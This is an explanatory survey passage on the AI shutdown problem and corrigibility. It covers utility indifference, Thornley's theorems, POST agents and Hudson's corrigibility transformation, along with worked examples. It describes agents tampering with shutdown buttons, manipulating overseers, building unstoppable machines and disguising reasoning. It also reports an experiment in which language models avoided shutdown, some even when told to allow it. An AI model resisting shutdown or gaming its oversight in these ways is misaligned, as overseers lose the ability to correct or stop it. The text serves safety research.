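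This method is a poor way to build a shutdown button. The agent would respond to whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default behavior, such as doing nothing. Nobody would press the button on an agent that does nothing, so the agent would ignore a real press. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method doesn't suit cases where people want actual control.

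Their other version ties the reward to real human decisions that the agent can't influence. The robot gains or loses points for a guest's drinks only if a human has checked that guest's ID, and the human checks only a few guests, chosen at random. Giving a teenager a wristband then earns the robot nothing at the bar, because whenever the teenager's drinks could affect its score, the human will have found the mistake. As with the counterfactual oracle, the reward comes from a small random sample that the agent can't change.

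*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal. With each action, the agent also decides whether to accept or refuse any update that people send through an official channel. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have under its original goal if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, not later ones.

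In Hudson's main example, an agent must cross a square where it may receive a shutdown request to reach its target. It can first detour to a button that blocks these requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour reduces the payoff by 1, the chance of a request is 50% and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
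| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. In effect, its payoff is frozen at what it would have expected without the shutdown. The reward arrives after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so an action that would inflate its beliefs or rewrite its goal can't raise the reward for choosing it.

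Hudson found that the method worked in simple simulated grids. Language models given a version of it as written instructions were also much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

The scheme still depends on a prediction of what would happen if the agent refused updates. An agent that always accepts updates never directly experiences the result of refusing them, so errors in the prediction could be hard to notice. Hudson also warns that the agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so has no downside for it, so designers should make sure that disrupting the official channel has at least a slight downside for the agent. More worryingly, the agent needs a working way to refuse a shutdown, and it will still have that option if training gives it a slightly different goal from the one Hudson describes.

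## Does the agent act as if the event could not happen?

Even if nobody can change the reference value, freezing payoffs has a drawback, because it makes the agent plan only for the case in which the event doesn't happen.

### Betting against the event

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief". Their Theorem 13 is about an unriggable event Z. Suppose the agent gets a constant reward c if Z happens, and a reward R that depends on its actions if Z doesn't happen. If Z has probability p, a plan is worth

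pc + (1 − p) × E[R | not Z].

The agent can't change p or c, so it chooses the plan with the highest expected R given that Z doesn't happen. An agent certain that Z could never happen would choose the same plan.

Such an agent will bet against Z at any odds. Suppose a random device has a 20% chance of shutting down a trading system tonight, and someone offers the system a bet that wins $1 if it stays on and loses $1,000 if it shuts down. The bet loses about $199 on average. But the system's reward after a shutdown is c however much money it has lost, so it accepts the bet for the 80% chance of winning $1. It would do the same if the possible loss were $1 million.

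The system's beliefs are accurate. If its owner asked how likely a shutdown was, it could correctly answer 20%. But its choices don't take into account what happens if it is shut down, which still matters to its owner.

Because c is a constant, the theorem has to assume that Z is unriggable. If the agent could influence Z, it would steer towards whichever case gave it more utility. The compensation term for a shutdown button removes that motive by rising and falling with the agent's prospects, but the agent still acts as if the event could not happen. Since the agent can influence whether people press the button, this leads to stranger behaviour than bad bets.

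### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent waiting for a coin toss. Its normal utility function, N, gives it 10 units if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, or it can build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

With the compensation term, the agent values each action at the N it expects given no press. If it just watches, that value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the expected N given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm.

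The arm doesn't make heads more likely. The coin still lands tails half the time and the agent shuts down, but the compensation term then raises its utility to 10.

Soares and colleagues compared this to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Once the arm exists, an unpressed button is good evidence that the coin landed heads, but it doesn't make the coin land heads. If the coin lands tails and the arm jams, the agent gets nothing. An agent that asked what would have happened without the press would value the arm at 5, the same as watching, and would have no reason to build it. Soares and colleagues thought this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left it to later work.

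The coin example is harmless, but the same reasoning can lead the agent to take reckless gambles. Suppose one project is certain to produce 50 units, and another has a 1% chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. If the agent can arrange for a press whenever the second project fails, it values that project at 100. The project actually produces 1 unit on average and ends in a shutdown 99% of the time.

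An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every setback, so that people press the button for it. Conversely, if people tend to shut the agent down after what it considers good news, it has a reason to change them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the 2015 paper, still considers this a serious obstacle. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a forum post, reproduces MIRI's argument that the obvious repairs keep making the agent believe that nobody can press the button. Such an agent would terrify its user after each setback, because it treats a setback followed by a press as impossible.

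### Neglected safeguards

An indifferent agent can also make a shutdown fail without interfering with the button. Suppose an agent starting a construction project has to write software for the heavy machinery. Programming the machines to stop when somebody presses the shutdown button would lower N by 1 unit. The utility function S, which rewards a proper shutdown, gives 10 units if everything stops and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

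| Machines | Utility without a press | S after a press | Compensation | Utility after a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on command | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Keep running | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds the machines that keep running. The designers included the −1,000 to prevent this, but the compensation cancels it. Soares and colleagues show in Theorem 6 that the agent makes this choice no matter how little it saves or how low the result scores under S.

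They considered this harder to fix than managing the news, because the agent's indifference comes from the cancellation itself. The problem also follows from asking the agent to pursue N in every other respect. A pure N-maximizer would take the extra unit, so an agent that behaves exactly like one before the press has to take it too. It isn't clear how much the agent should give up to keep its machines stoppable. If it had to do so no matter how many resources that took, it might use them all up checking the machines repeatedly.

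The same neglect affects agents that learn their goals from people. *Learning values versus indifference* describes an AI that will ask humans whether to make cake or cause deaths, and will adopt whichever goal they choose. If the AI is indifferent to the answer, it has no incentive to influence what people say, but it also has no incentive to make sure they are asked.

### What indifference secures

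Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what else an indifferent agent needs to be safe. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. It shuts down whenever a person tells it to. It makes sure the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them. And shutting it down leaves the person, on average, with at least a neutral level of utility, which prevents the agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable. They prove that such an agent does the person no harm on average.

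Utility indifference achieves a weaker version of this, in which the agent obeys every request that people actually make but might not obey others. Even that takes four assumptions:

- The agent's normal work leaves the person vigilant.
- Whatever the agent did earlier, it can still shut down completely.
- The person always has some chance of giving either instruction.
- A shutdown is never harmful on average, whatever the agent has done.

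The second assumption is the one that fails in the construction example, because the agent builds machines that it can't stop.

The first is also doubtful. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. Suppose flattery adds a minute to the average conversation and makes half of the people who would be better off leaving forget to leave. An indifferent chatbot doesn't flatter people to avoid a shutdown, but it still flatters them for the extra minute, because the harm to their judgment doesn't count against it. Holtman's factory agent disabled its own button for a similar reason.

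So indifference removes a reason to interfere with people's decisions without giving the agent a reason not to. That may be enough if interference is difficult or takes many resources, but a chatbot persuades people as part of its ordinary work, so it could interfere with little extra effort.

### The wristband robot

The robot in Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example gives everyone a wristband, but stops doing so once its reward depends on an event it can't influence. The arithmetic for a single guest shows why.

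The robot receives a penalty for mistakes that a human catches. It also loses a point whenever it asks for ID or serves someone without a wristband. The lost point outweighs the benefit of asking for ID.

If the robot gives a young-looking guest a wristband, it has a 2 in 300 chance of a penalty and otherwise gains a point at the bar, for an average of 296/300. If it refuses, it has a 1 in 300 chance of a penalty, but the human who catches the mistake also gives the guest a wristband. The robot then gains a point at the bar, which cancels the penalty, so it averages zero. The robot therefore does better by giving the wristband. The case for giving one to an older-looking guest is even stronger, so everybody gets one.

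Under the first fix, the policy counterfactual, the reward depends on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. Serving the young-looking guest loses a third of a point on average, so the robot wouldn't serve them even if they had a wristband. Giving them one only risks a penalty.

The second fix, the causal counterfactual, counts the guest's drinks only if a human has checked the guest. A wristband then leads to a rewarded drink only if the guest is an adult and a human checks them. The chance of this is 1 in 300, which doesn't make up for the 2 in 300 chance of a penalty.

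| What the reward for drinks depends on | Average if the robot gives a wristband | Average if it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the guest has a wristband | +0.987 | 0 |
| Whether the guest would have one if the robot always asked for ID | −0.007 | 0 |
| Whether the guest has a wristband, counting only guests a human checked | −0.003 | 0 |

The causal counterfactual makes good use of effective disbelief. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the robot makes the same decisions as it would if its whole reward counted only when a human checks the guest, so it acts as if a human will check everyone. It therefore ignores the case it could otherwise exploit, in which a guest goes unchecked. With a shutdown button, however, the agent ignores the case in which the button is pressed, which is when people most need it to behave well.

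Unlike the policy counterfactual, the causal counterfactual also leaves people in control. The robot serves whoever has a wristband after the human's checks, even if the human overruled its decision at the door.

The definition of the causal counterfactual rules out managing the news by requiring the replacement event to be statistically independent of the reward it switches on. The tiny arm breaks this condition because it makes a press depend on the coin.

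### A button that sometimes works by itself

Causal indifference applies a similar idea to the shutdown button. The agent imagines that someone it cannot influence sets the instruction, and chooses the plan that does best on average across "continue" and "shut down". In the construction example, stoppable machines score 99 + 10 = 109 and unstoppable ones score 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent builds stoppable machines. The coin still has an even chance of landing heads when an outsider sets the instruction to "continue", so the arm adds nothing.

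Carey and Everitt show that this method needs weaker assumptions than utility indifference. It requires only that some plan keeps the agent stoppable, because the agent will now look for such a plan. But the method still assumes that people stay vigilant. In their counterexample, manipulating a person brings the agent a small direct benefit and makes the person miss half of the shutdowns they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, however small the benefit.

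*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a way to build such an agent. A hidden device very occasionally jams the button, and equally rarely presses it. The rest of the time the button works normally. The agent's utility is N when the device jams the button, S when the device presses it, and zero otherwise. The agent can't tell what the device is doing, so it has to behave well under both N and S until it sees whether the button is down. It has no reason to push or guard the button, because neither makes a difference when the device is controlling the button, and its utility is zero the rest of the time. It may still gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which goal it will have.

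Taylor's first objection is that this agent still makes bad bets. Suppose people try to press the button 20% of the time. The button almost always goes down when somebody pushes it and stays up otherwise. But the agent only cares about the rare cases where the button's position doesn't depend on what people do, and in those cases the two fail to match half the time. If the agent values money under both goals, it will accept a bet that wins $3 if they don't match and loses $1 if they do, even though it will lose the dollar almost every time.

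The second objection, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more serious. If people push the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs. A jammed button is one of the cases the agent cares about, so it has a reason to prevent this resistance, for example by manipulating people in advance. People could promise to do nothing if the button fails, but they would be foolish to keep that promise.

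Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly everything that is likely to happen. Unlike utility indifference, this version makes the agent prepare for a shutdown, but it does so by making the agent care only about malfunctions. Taylor wasn't sure that any version of indifference could avoid this.

### Compensation that keeps up with the news

A less drastic fix keeps the compensation but calculates it from the agent's situation when the button is pressed. One reply to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* illustrates this with two people walking around London. Bob earns £1 for each minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 for the longer walk.

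Bob can't gain by arranging a press after bad luck. If he gets stuck in traffic and is now 50 minutes from the bridge, the calculation starts from 50 minutes, and the lost half hour still costs him £30. Armstrong's original construction has the same feature, since it groups worlds with the same history up to the event.

A clever agent can, however, leave the calculation with nothing to average. If the tiny arm always presses the button after tails, there are no cases of tails without a press. One commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a later post by Armstrong, worked through an example. An AI that wants paperclips builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, each enough for one paperclip, so it should make 5.5 paperclips on average. But the AI designs the helper to press a button that switches the AI's goal to staples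 whenever the helper receives 5 units or fewer. The average without a press is then 8 paperclips. If the AI gets compensation based on that average, it expects 8 in every case, so it has raised its expected payoff by choosing when the button is pressed.

Armstrong replied that pressing the button should only start the change of goals, which should have a tiny chance of failing. The compensation then depends on what happens when somebody presses the button and the change fails. In those cases the helper has 1 to 5 units and makes 3 paperclips on average. The AI now expects 8 paperclips half the time and 3 the other half, which again averages 5.5, so it gains nothing from the scheme. Armstrong conceded that the AI would still bet at any odds against its goal ever changing.

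The agent also still neglects to prepare for the event. Suppose Bob could take a route that is one minute longer but passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral. He won't take it, because he is compensated for any extra walk to the cathedral. The source of the London example accepts this, and asks why MIRI still calls the problem open when this method switches goals without giving the agent any reason to control the switch. That is a fair question if only the switch matters, but MIRI also wants the agent to install the same button on every machine it builds, and an agent like Bob has no reason to do that.

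*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* starts from this second requirement. The agent must keep its options open, so that it doesn't create successors that would resist a shutdown. According to a comment on the MIRI post, the proposal's author, John Wentworth, argues that the agent avoids managing the news because it imagines somebody setting the button's position instead of conditioning on that position.

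Hudson's method, which rewards an agent according to what it would achieve if it refused every update, also avoids managing the news. If the agent with the tiny arm refused to shut down after tails, it would get nothing, so the arm is worth no more than watching. In its basic form, though, the method gives the agent no credit for preparing for a shutdown, because the reward is calculated as if the agent would refuse. Hudson's *Defining corrigible and useful goals* points out that people could still halt even a paperclip maximizer built this way in the middle of a takeover by saying "please stop". This is an advantage over an agent that resists, provided that the takeover doesn't already depend on machines that nobody can stop. A commenter on the MIRI post who favors the method notes that it relies on AI systems pursuing their reward and reasoning about what their actions cause.

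### Double indifference

All versions that use the agent's own expectations give it a reason to distort them. Armstrong's double indifference adds a second compensation to prevent this. *Example of double indifference* uses an agent whose goal is about to change and a coin the agent believes is fair. The agent now gets 1 unit for heads, but after the change it will get 1 unit for tails instead. The usual compensation is its expected payoff under the old goal minus its expected payoff under the new one, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

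Before the change, the agent can alter its own beliefs to become certain of heads. Its later self will then calculate the compensation as 1 − 0 = 1. When it decides to do this, the agent knows the coin is fair, so it expects 0.5 from the new goal plus 1 in compensation, for a total of 1.5 instead of 0.5. This can be worthwhile even if the false belief leads to bad decisions later.

The second compensation applies when the agent changes how it forms its expectations. It adds the first compensation as the agent would calculate it now and subtracts the amount the altered agent will calculate. Here that is 0 − 1 = −1, which brings the total back to 0.5. The agent then gains nothing by fooling itself, and if it has later decisions to make, it has a reason to keep its judgment accurate. It can still adopt a better way of forming expectations.

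An agent could still adopt bad beliefs briefly to collect the second compensation when it corrects them. Armstrong prevents this by subtracting all later payments from each payment. This subtraction is unnecessary if the agent never expects its future estimates to be higher or lower on average than its present ones, because the second compensation is then always zero.

Double indifference protects the reference value but doesn't stop the agent from planning as if its goal will never change. A later variant, stratified indifference, had trouble with correlations. *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* concludes that the method doesn't do what its author intended when an AI can't affect the probability of either of two events but can decide whether they happen together. One event determines which goal people choose, and the other determines how well each goal turns out.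 The tiny arm gives an agent the same kind of power, because it links the button to the coin without changing the odds of heads.

### Traders and policyholders

Traders with frozen contracts show a mild form of effective disbelief. Suppose a contract on a leader leaving office is worth 30 cents if he lives, and a trader discovers that his chance of dying before the deadline is 90% rather than 10%. A contract that pays in full on death would rise from 37 cents to 93. A frozen contract would stay at 30, so people who trade only frozen contracts have no reason to investigate the leader's health.

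But a trader ignores the possibility of the event only when trading the contract. The same trader would refuse to risk $1,000 to win $1 in a separate bet on the leader's survival, because no exchange would cover that loss. A compensation term freezes an AI's entire utility, so the distortion affects everything the AI does.

In theory, managing the news is possible in a market too. Suppose a leader has a 30% chance of leaving office, and plotters will kill him if he privately decides to stay, so he survives only if he leaves. The price of a frozen contract reflects the chance that he leaves given that he doesn't die, so traders who knew about the plot might pay close to $1 for it. In practice, few traders know about such plots. And if the leader announces his decision to stay before the plotters kill him, the price falls and the contract freezes at the lower price.

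Insurance has a much bigger problem with neglect. Suppose sprinklers would cost the owner of a $1 million warehouse $4,000 a year and cut the annual risk of its burning down from 2% to 1%. An uninsured owner would save an expected $10,000 a year and should install them. A fully insured owner would save nothing, and one with a $50,000 deductible would save an expected $500 a year.

A much larger deductible would persuade the owner to install sprinklers, but the equivalent for an AI would give it a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Insurers can also charge less for a building with sprinklers, and this approach transfers better to AI. The owner gets, say, a $6,000 discount whether or not there is a fire. Holtman's penalty for an agent that couldn't do its job after a button press likewise encourages the agent to prepare, whether or not anybody presses the button.

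## What the theorems rule out, and designs that avoid them

An agent with utility indifference leaves its shutdown button alone, but it also accepts terrible bets and neglects its safeguards. Several theorems show that problems like these are hard to avoid. Each theorem relies on assumptions, so designers can look for solutions in agents that don't satisfy them.

### Three theorems about the button

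*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can tamper with their own shutdown button. These theorems apply to more kinds of agent than the earlier ones by Soares and colleagues, which covered only agents that maximize expected utility.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, which might be 20% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 30% if it tries to cause one. An agent that would rather stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that would rather shut down will reliably try to cause one. The proof has three main steps:

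1. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, so it treats each action as a gamble between staying on and shutting down.
2. It doesn't care about tampering as such. Staying on is therefore equally good whichever action it took, and so is shutting down.
3. The actions now differ only in their odds. An agent that prefers staying on also prefers a 90% chance of staying on to an 80% or 70% chance, so it tries to prevent the press.

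The proof also assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Replacing part of a gamble with something the agent considers equally good doesn't change how much it values the gamble. Its ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on what other options it has.

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down. The second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and can find from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. Also assume that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

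If this agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 5, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run, and that long run to a short run with 2. For each long run, there is therefore at most one short run that the agent values equally, so it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could lead it to tamper with the button.

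The third theorem shows that a patient agent will often tamper even though tampering usually takes time or resources. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. Suppose it also considers a shutdown tonight exactly as good as staying on tomorrow and discovering nothing. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. If it would rather shut down, it will make similar sacrifices to get the shutdown button pressed.

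Thornley points out that Armstrong's compensation violates the assumption that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on which other options are available. Suppose an agent compares shutting down with carrying on and earning 60 units. If 60 is the best it could do, the compensation makes a shutdown worth 60, and the agent is indifferent. If it could also have earned 100, the same shutdown is worth 100, and the agent prefers it to earning 60. Better prospects raise the value of both carrying on and shutting down, so they never give the agent a reason to tamper. The compensation keeps the other main assumptions, including complete preferences and patience.

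A designer could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, and the second step of the first proof would then fail. Thornley doubts this is reliable. As with the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, the agent may find forms of tampering that the training didn't cover. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity.

### Sensible bets or indifference

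A 2023 forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that two attractive conditions conflict:

- **Sane bets:** if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action gives a higher expected utility when the event happens and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever it does to the odds.

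In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war. An agent wants to profit by betting on the result, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is such a persuasive peacemaker that the country he visits will probably surrender, so that country has a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 units to carry a bet against the country he visits.

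| Choice | Courier visits | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| D | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

A and B give the same odds, so an agent that makes sane bets prefers B to A. For the same reason, it prefers D to C. But C pays 0.1 more than B whichever country wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer C to B, and likewise A to D. The agent therefore prefers A to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat this cycle indefinitely.

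A similar example exists for any agent that values at least two outcomes differently, so every design must give up one of the conditions. The conditions conflict because a sensible bet on an event gives the bettor a stake in it.

The compensation term preserves weak indifference but gives up sensible betting, which is why an indifferent agent would risk $1 million to win $1. Traders with frozen contracts can still bet sensibly on the leader's survival elsewhere, but they give up indifference because the freeze doesn't remove the stake those outside bets give them in the outcome.

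However, people do not always want sane bets. A commenter on the post imagines an AI whose job is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that makes people cleverer and ensures they never want to shut the AI down. If nobody would press the shutdown button in either case, the sane-bets condition favors the virus because it works faster. The commenter suggests that a good design has to account for how people would have decided without the AI's interference.

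### Do the theorems show that shutdown is hard?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions what Thornley's proofs show about catastrophic risk, without disputing the proofs themselves. The first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to shut down, and the agent might still comply when asked. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the street than drop it, but drops it when told to.

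A request can change an agent's choice either by giving it new information or because the agent respects people's wishes. As an example of the first, suppose an agent expects 100 units from carrying on, and an urgent request to stop then convinces it that there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000, or −405, so the agent would rather shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes isn't indifferent to tampering after somebody has told it to stop, so the theorem's assumption fails.

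Both replies require an agent that cares to some extent about what people want. Thorstad argues that this is a modest requirement, because an agent can fall short of doing everything people want without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His argument works well against anyone who treats the theorems as evidence that catastrophe is likely. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants a button that works even when the agent's goals have gone badly wrong, which is the case Armstrong had in mind.

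Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which describes unfamiliar situations where a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, however strange that goal is elsewhere. Modern systems generalize better than this assumption implies. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

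Experimental evidence on whether models avoid shutdown is mixed. Thorstad discusses a test in which 13 language models worked through math problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88–95% of the time. When told to allow it, o3 and GPT-5 avoided it at most 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still avoided it 72% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. These are 2025 models on a harmless task, so the results are weak evidence either way about today's agents.

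Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a design that resembles the obedient dog. They derive Thornley's results from the assumption that the value of a shutdown doesn't depend on the task, or the other way round. Their design makes the value of a shutdown depend on what the person has asked for, and gives the instruction priority over any amount of success at the task. They acknowledge that this would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences. The priority would also have to cover attempts to influence people, because an agent that always obeys may still prefer one instruction to another.

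### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution is to give up complete preferences. People often lack a preference between two options without being exactly indifferent. Someone who can't choose between working as a teacher or a chef usually still can't choose if the chef's salary goes up by $100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made them prefer the chef job.

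In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to lack preferences in this way between any two outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if the runs were equally long. But it would have no preference between the short run and the long run in any of the 36 pairs, and would choose at random.

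Real agents can usually change only the odds of running for longer. Thornley proved that POST and some other conditions together lead an agent to ignore its influence on those odds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues write in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) that such an agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes an example of an AI drafting a speech for a mayor. The AI can spend some of its time making a late shutdown more likely, which leaves less time for the speech.

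| Choice | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, speech scores 4 | 40% chance, speech scores 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% chance, speech scores 3 | 70% chance, speech scores 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score changes the odds, but a POST agent that meets the other conditions does not, because changing them makes the speech a point worse no matter when the shutdown comes.

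A POST agent applies weak indifference to shutdown times, so it must bet unreasonably in some cases. It adds up the utility it expects for each possible running time without weighting them by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shutdown today, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins 3 units if the shutdown happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet loses 0.96 units on average, but the agent adds 3 and −1, gets 2, and accepts. This is still an improvement on utility indifference, which gives no weight to what happens after a shutdown. A POST agent would refuse a bet that loses $1 million if the shutdown happens and wins $1 if it doesn't.

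### Training an agent to choose at random

To train such an agent, researchers put it in the same situation many times, without letting it remember the earlier rounds, and pay it less for a running time it has already chosen often. In a simple grid where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin worth c in round i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same running time, k is the number of available running times, and m is the most the agent could collect in that time.

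Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two running times, and the agent took the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a short run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The agent can't alternate between long and short runs because it doesn't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is to pick a running time at random, with equal probability, and then collect as much as it can in that time.

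Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents this way. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. On a scale where an even split between two running times scores 1, their agents scored about 0.75, while ordinary agents scored 0. They also collected about 74% of the coins available in the time they chose, compared with 64–67% for ordinary agents, possibly because the random choices kept them from memorizing the training grids. But this percentage ignores the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run.

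The later version also reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen gave the longer run an average probability of 99.5% and Llama gave it 79%. After training, both were close to 50%. The more important test used problems like the mayor's speech, which were not part of the training. The average probability of paying to delay a shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

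That is encouraging, since the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. But a 23–30% chance of interfering is far too high for a safety device. Llama also overgeneralized from its training and tended to avoid affecting the shutdown time, even when doing so would have improved its work at every possible running time.

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it hurts performance. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run, but a POST agent chooses at random and collects 51 on average. The loss grows without limit as the long run's payoff increases. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes.

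The loss arises when the agent can choose how long it runs, so developers could avoid much of it by setting the running time themselves. Thornley argues that POST agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, though Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

Hudson objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. If one command in a million fails, the agent might sacrifice a lot of useful work to prepare for that case. Another worry is that reliable POST training may be as hard as giving the agent good goals, which would make POST a poor backup. Thornley answers that POST is a simple rule, and that developers can reward it accurately because they can easily see how long an agent ran.

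### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation leaves preferences complete but makes the agent care only about its next reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out. That reward is the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused every official update, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them.

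The earlier grid example, with its 50% chance of a shutdown request, shows why the agent needs the option to refuse. Without that option, going directly to the target is worth 5 and blocking requests first is worth 9, so the agent blocks them. It does this even if it maximizes only its next reward, because that reward includes the long-run value. If it can refuse without penalty, going directly is worth 10, so it has no reason to block requests first.

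Theorem 3.1 applies to any goal that places no value on its own survival. The new goal is then corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would be the same if official updates had no effect on its goal. Until the first update request arrives, the agent also achieves as much as it would have under the original goal.

In the proof, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of refusal value and bonus. The refusal value assumes that no official update takes effect, so it stays the same whether or not updates work. This makes the goal corrigible. The bonus is the same for every action that accepts updates, so it doesn't change which of them ranks highest. The agent therefore does what the original goal recommends and also accepts updates.

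The performance result assumes that the world reacts to the agent's actions and not to its goal, which is similar to one of Holtman's conditions. Hudson expects any real departure from this assumption to help, because people will cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction. The paper also proves that the agent will let people stop an action partway through.

An extension covers the machines and programs the agent builds. It adds a large penalty for creating agents that resist updates, and calculates rewards as if the agent could also refuse updates sent to its creations. This would help with the construction agent that saved one unit by building machines nobody could stop. But designers have to know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates, but that list might not include software for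 heavy machinery.

### Results in grids and language models

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent has to cross a square that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. The table shows what agents did under five kinds of training when only the official shutdown square was active.

| Training | Accepted the shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the square first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8% | 86% | 0% |
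| Small reward for accepting | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| No option to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The transformed agents accepted practically every request. The agents that could not refuse usually disabled the square, as the theory predicts.

The failure of the large reward is less informative. The agents trained with it received 128 for accepting a shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, so they should have accepted. But they had first practiced routes on which they refused shutdowns, and apparently hadn't unlearned the habit. The comparison therefore partly measures how quickly each kind of training works. The transformation has an advantage because it gives its bonus for every action, whether or not a shutdown is requested.

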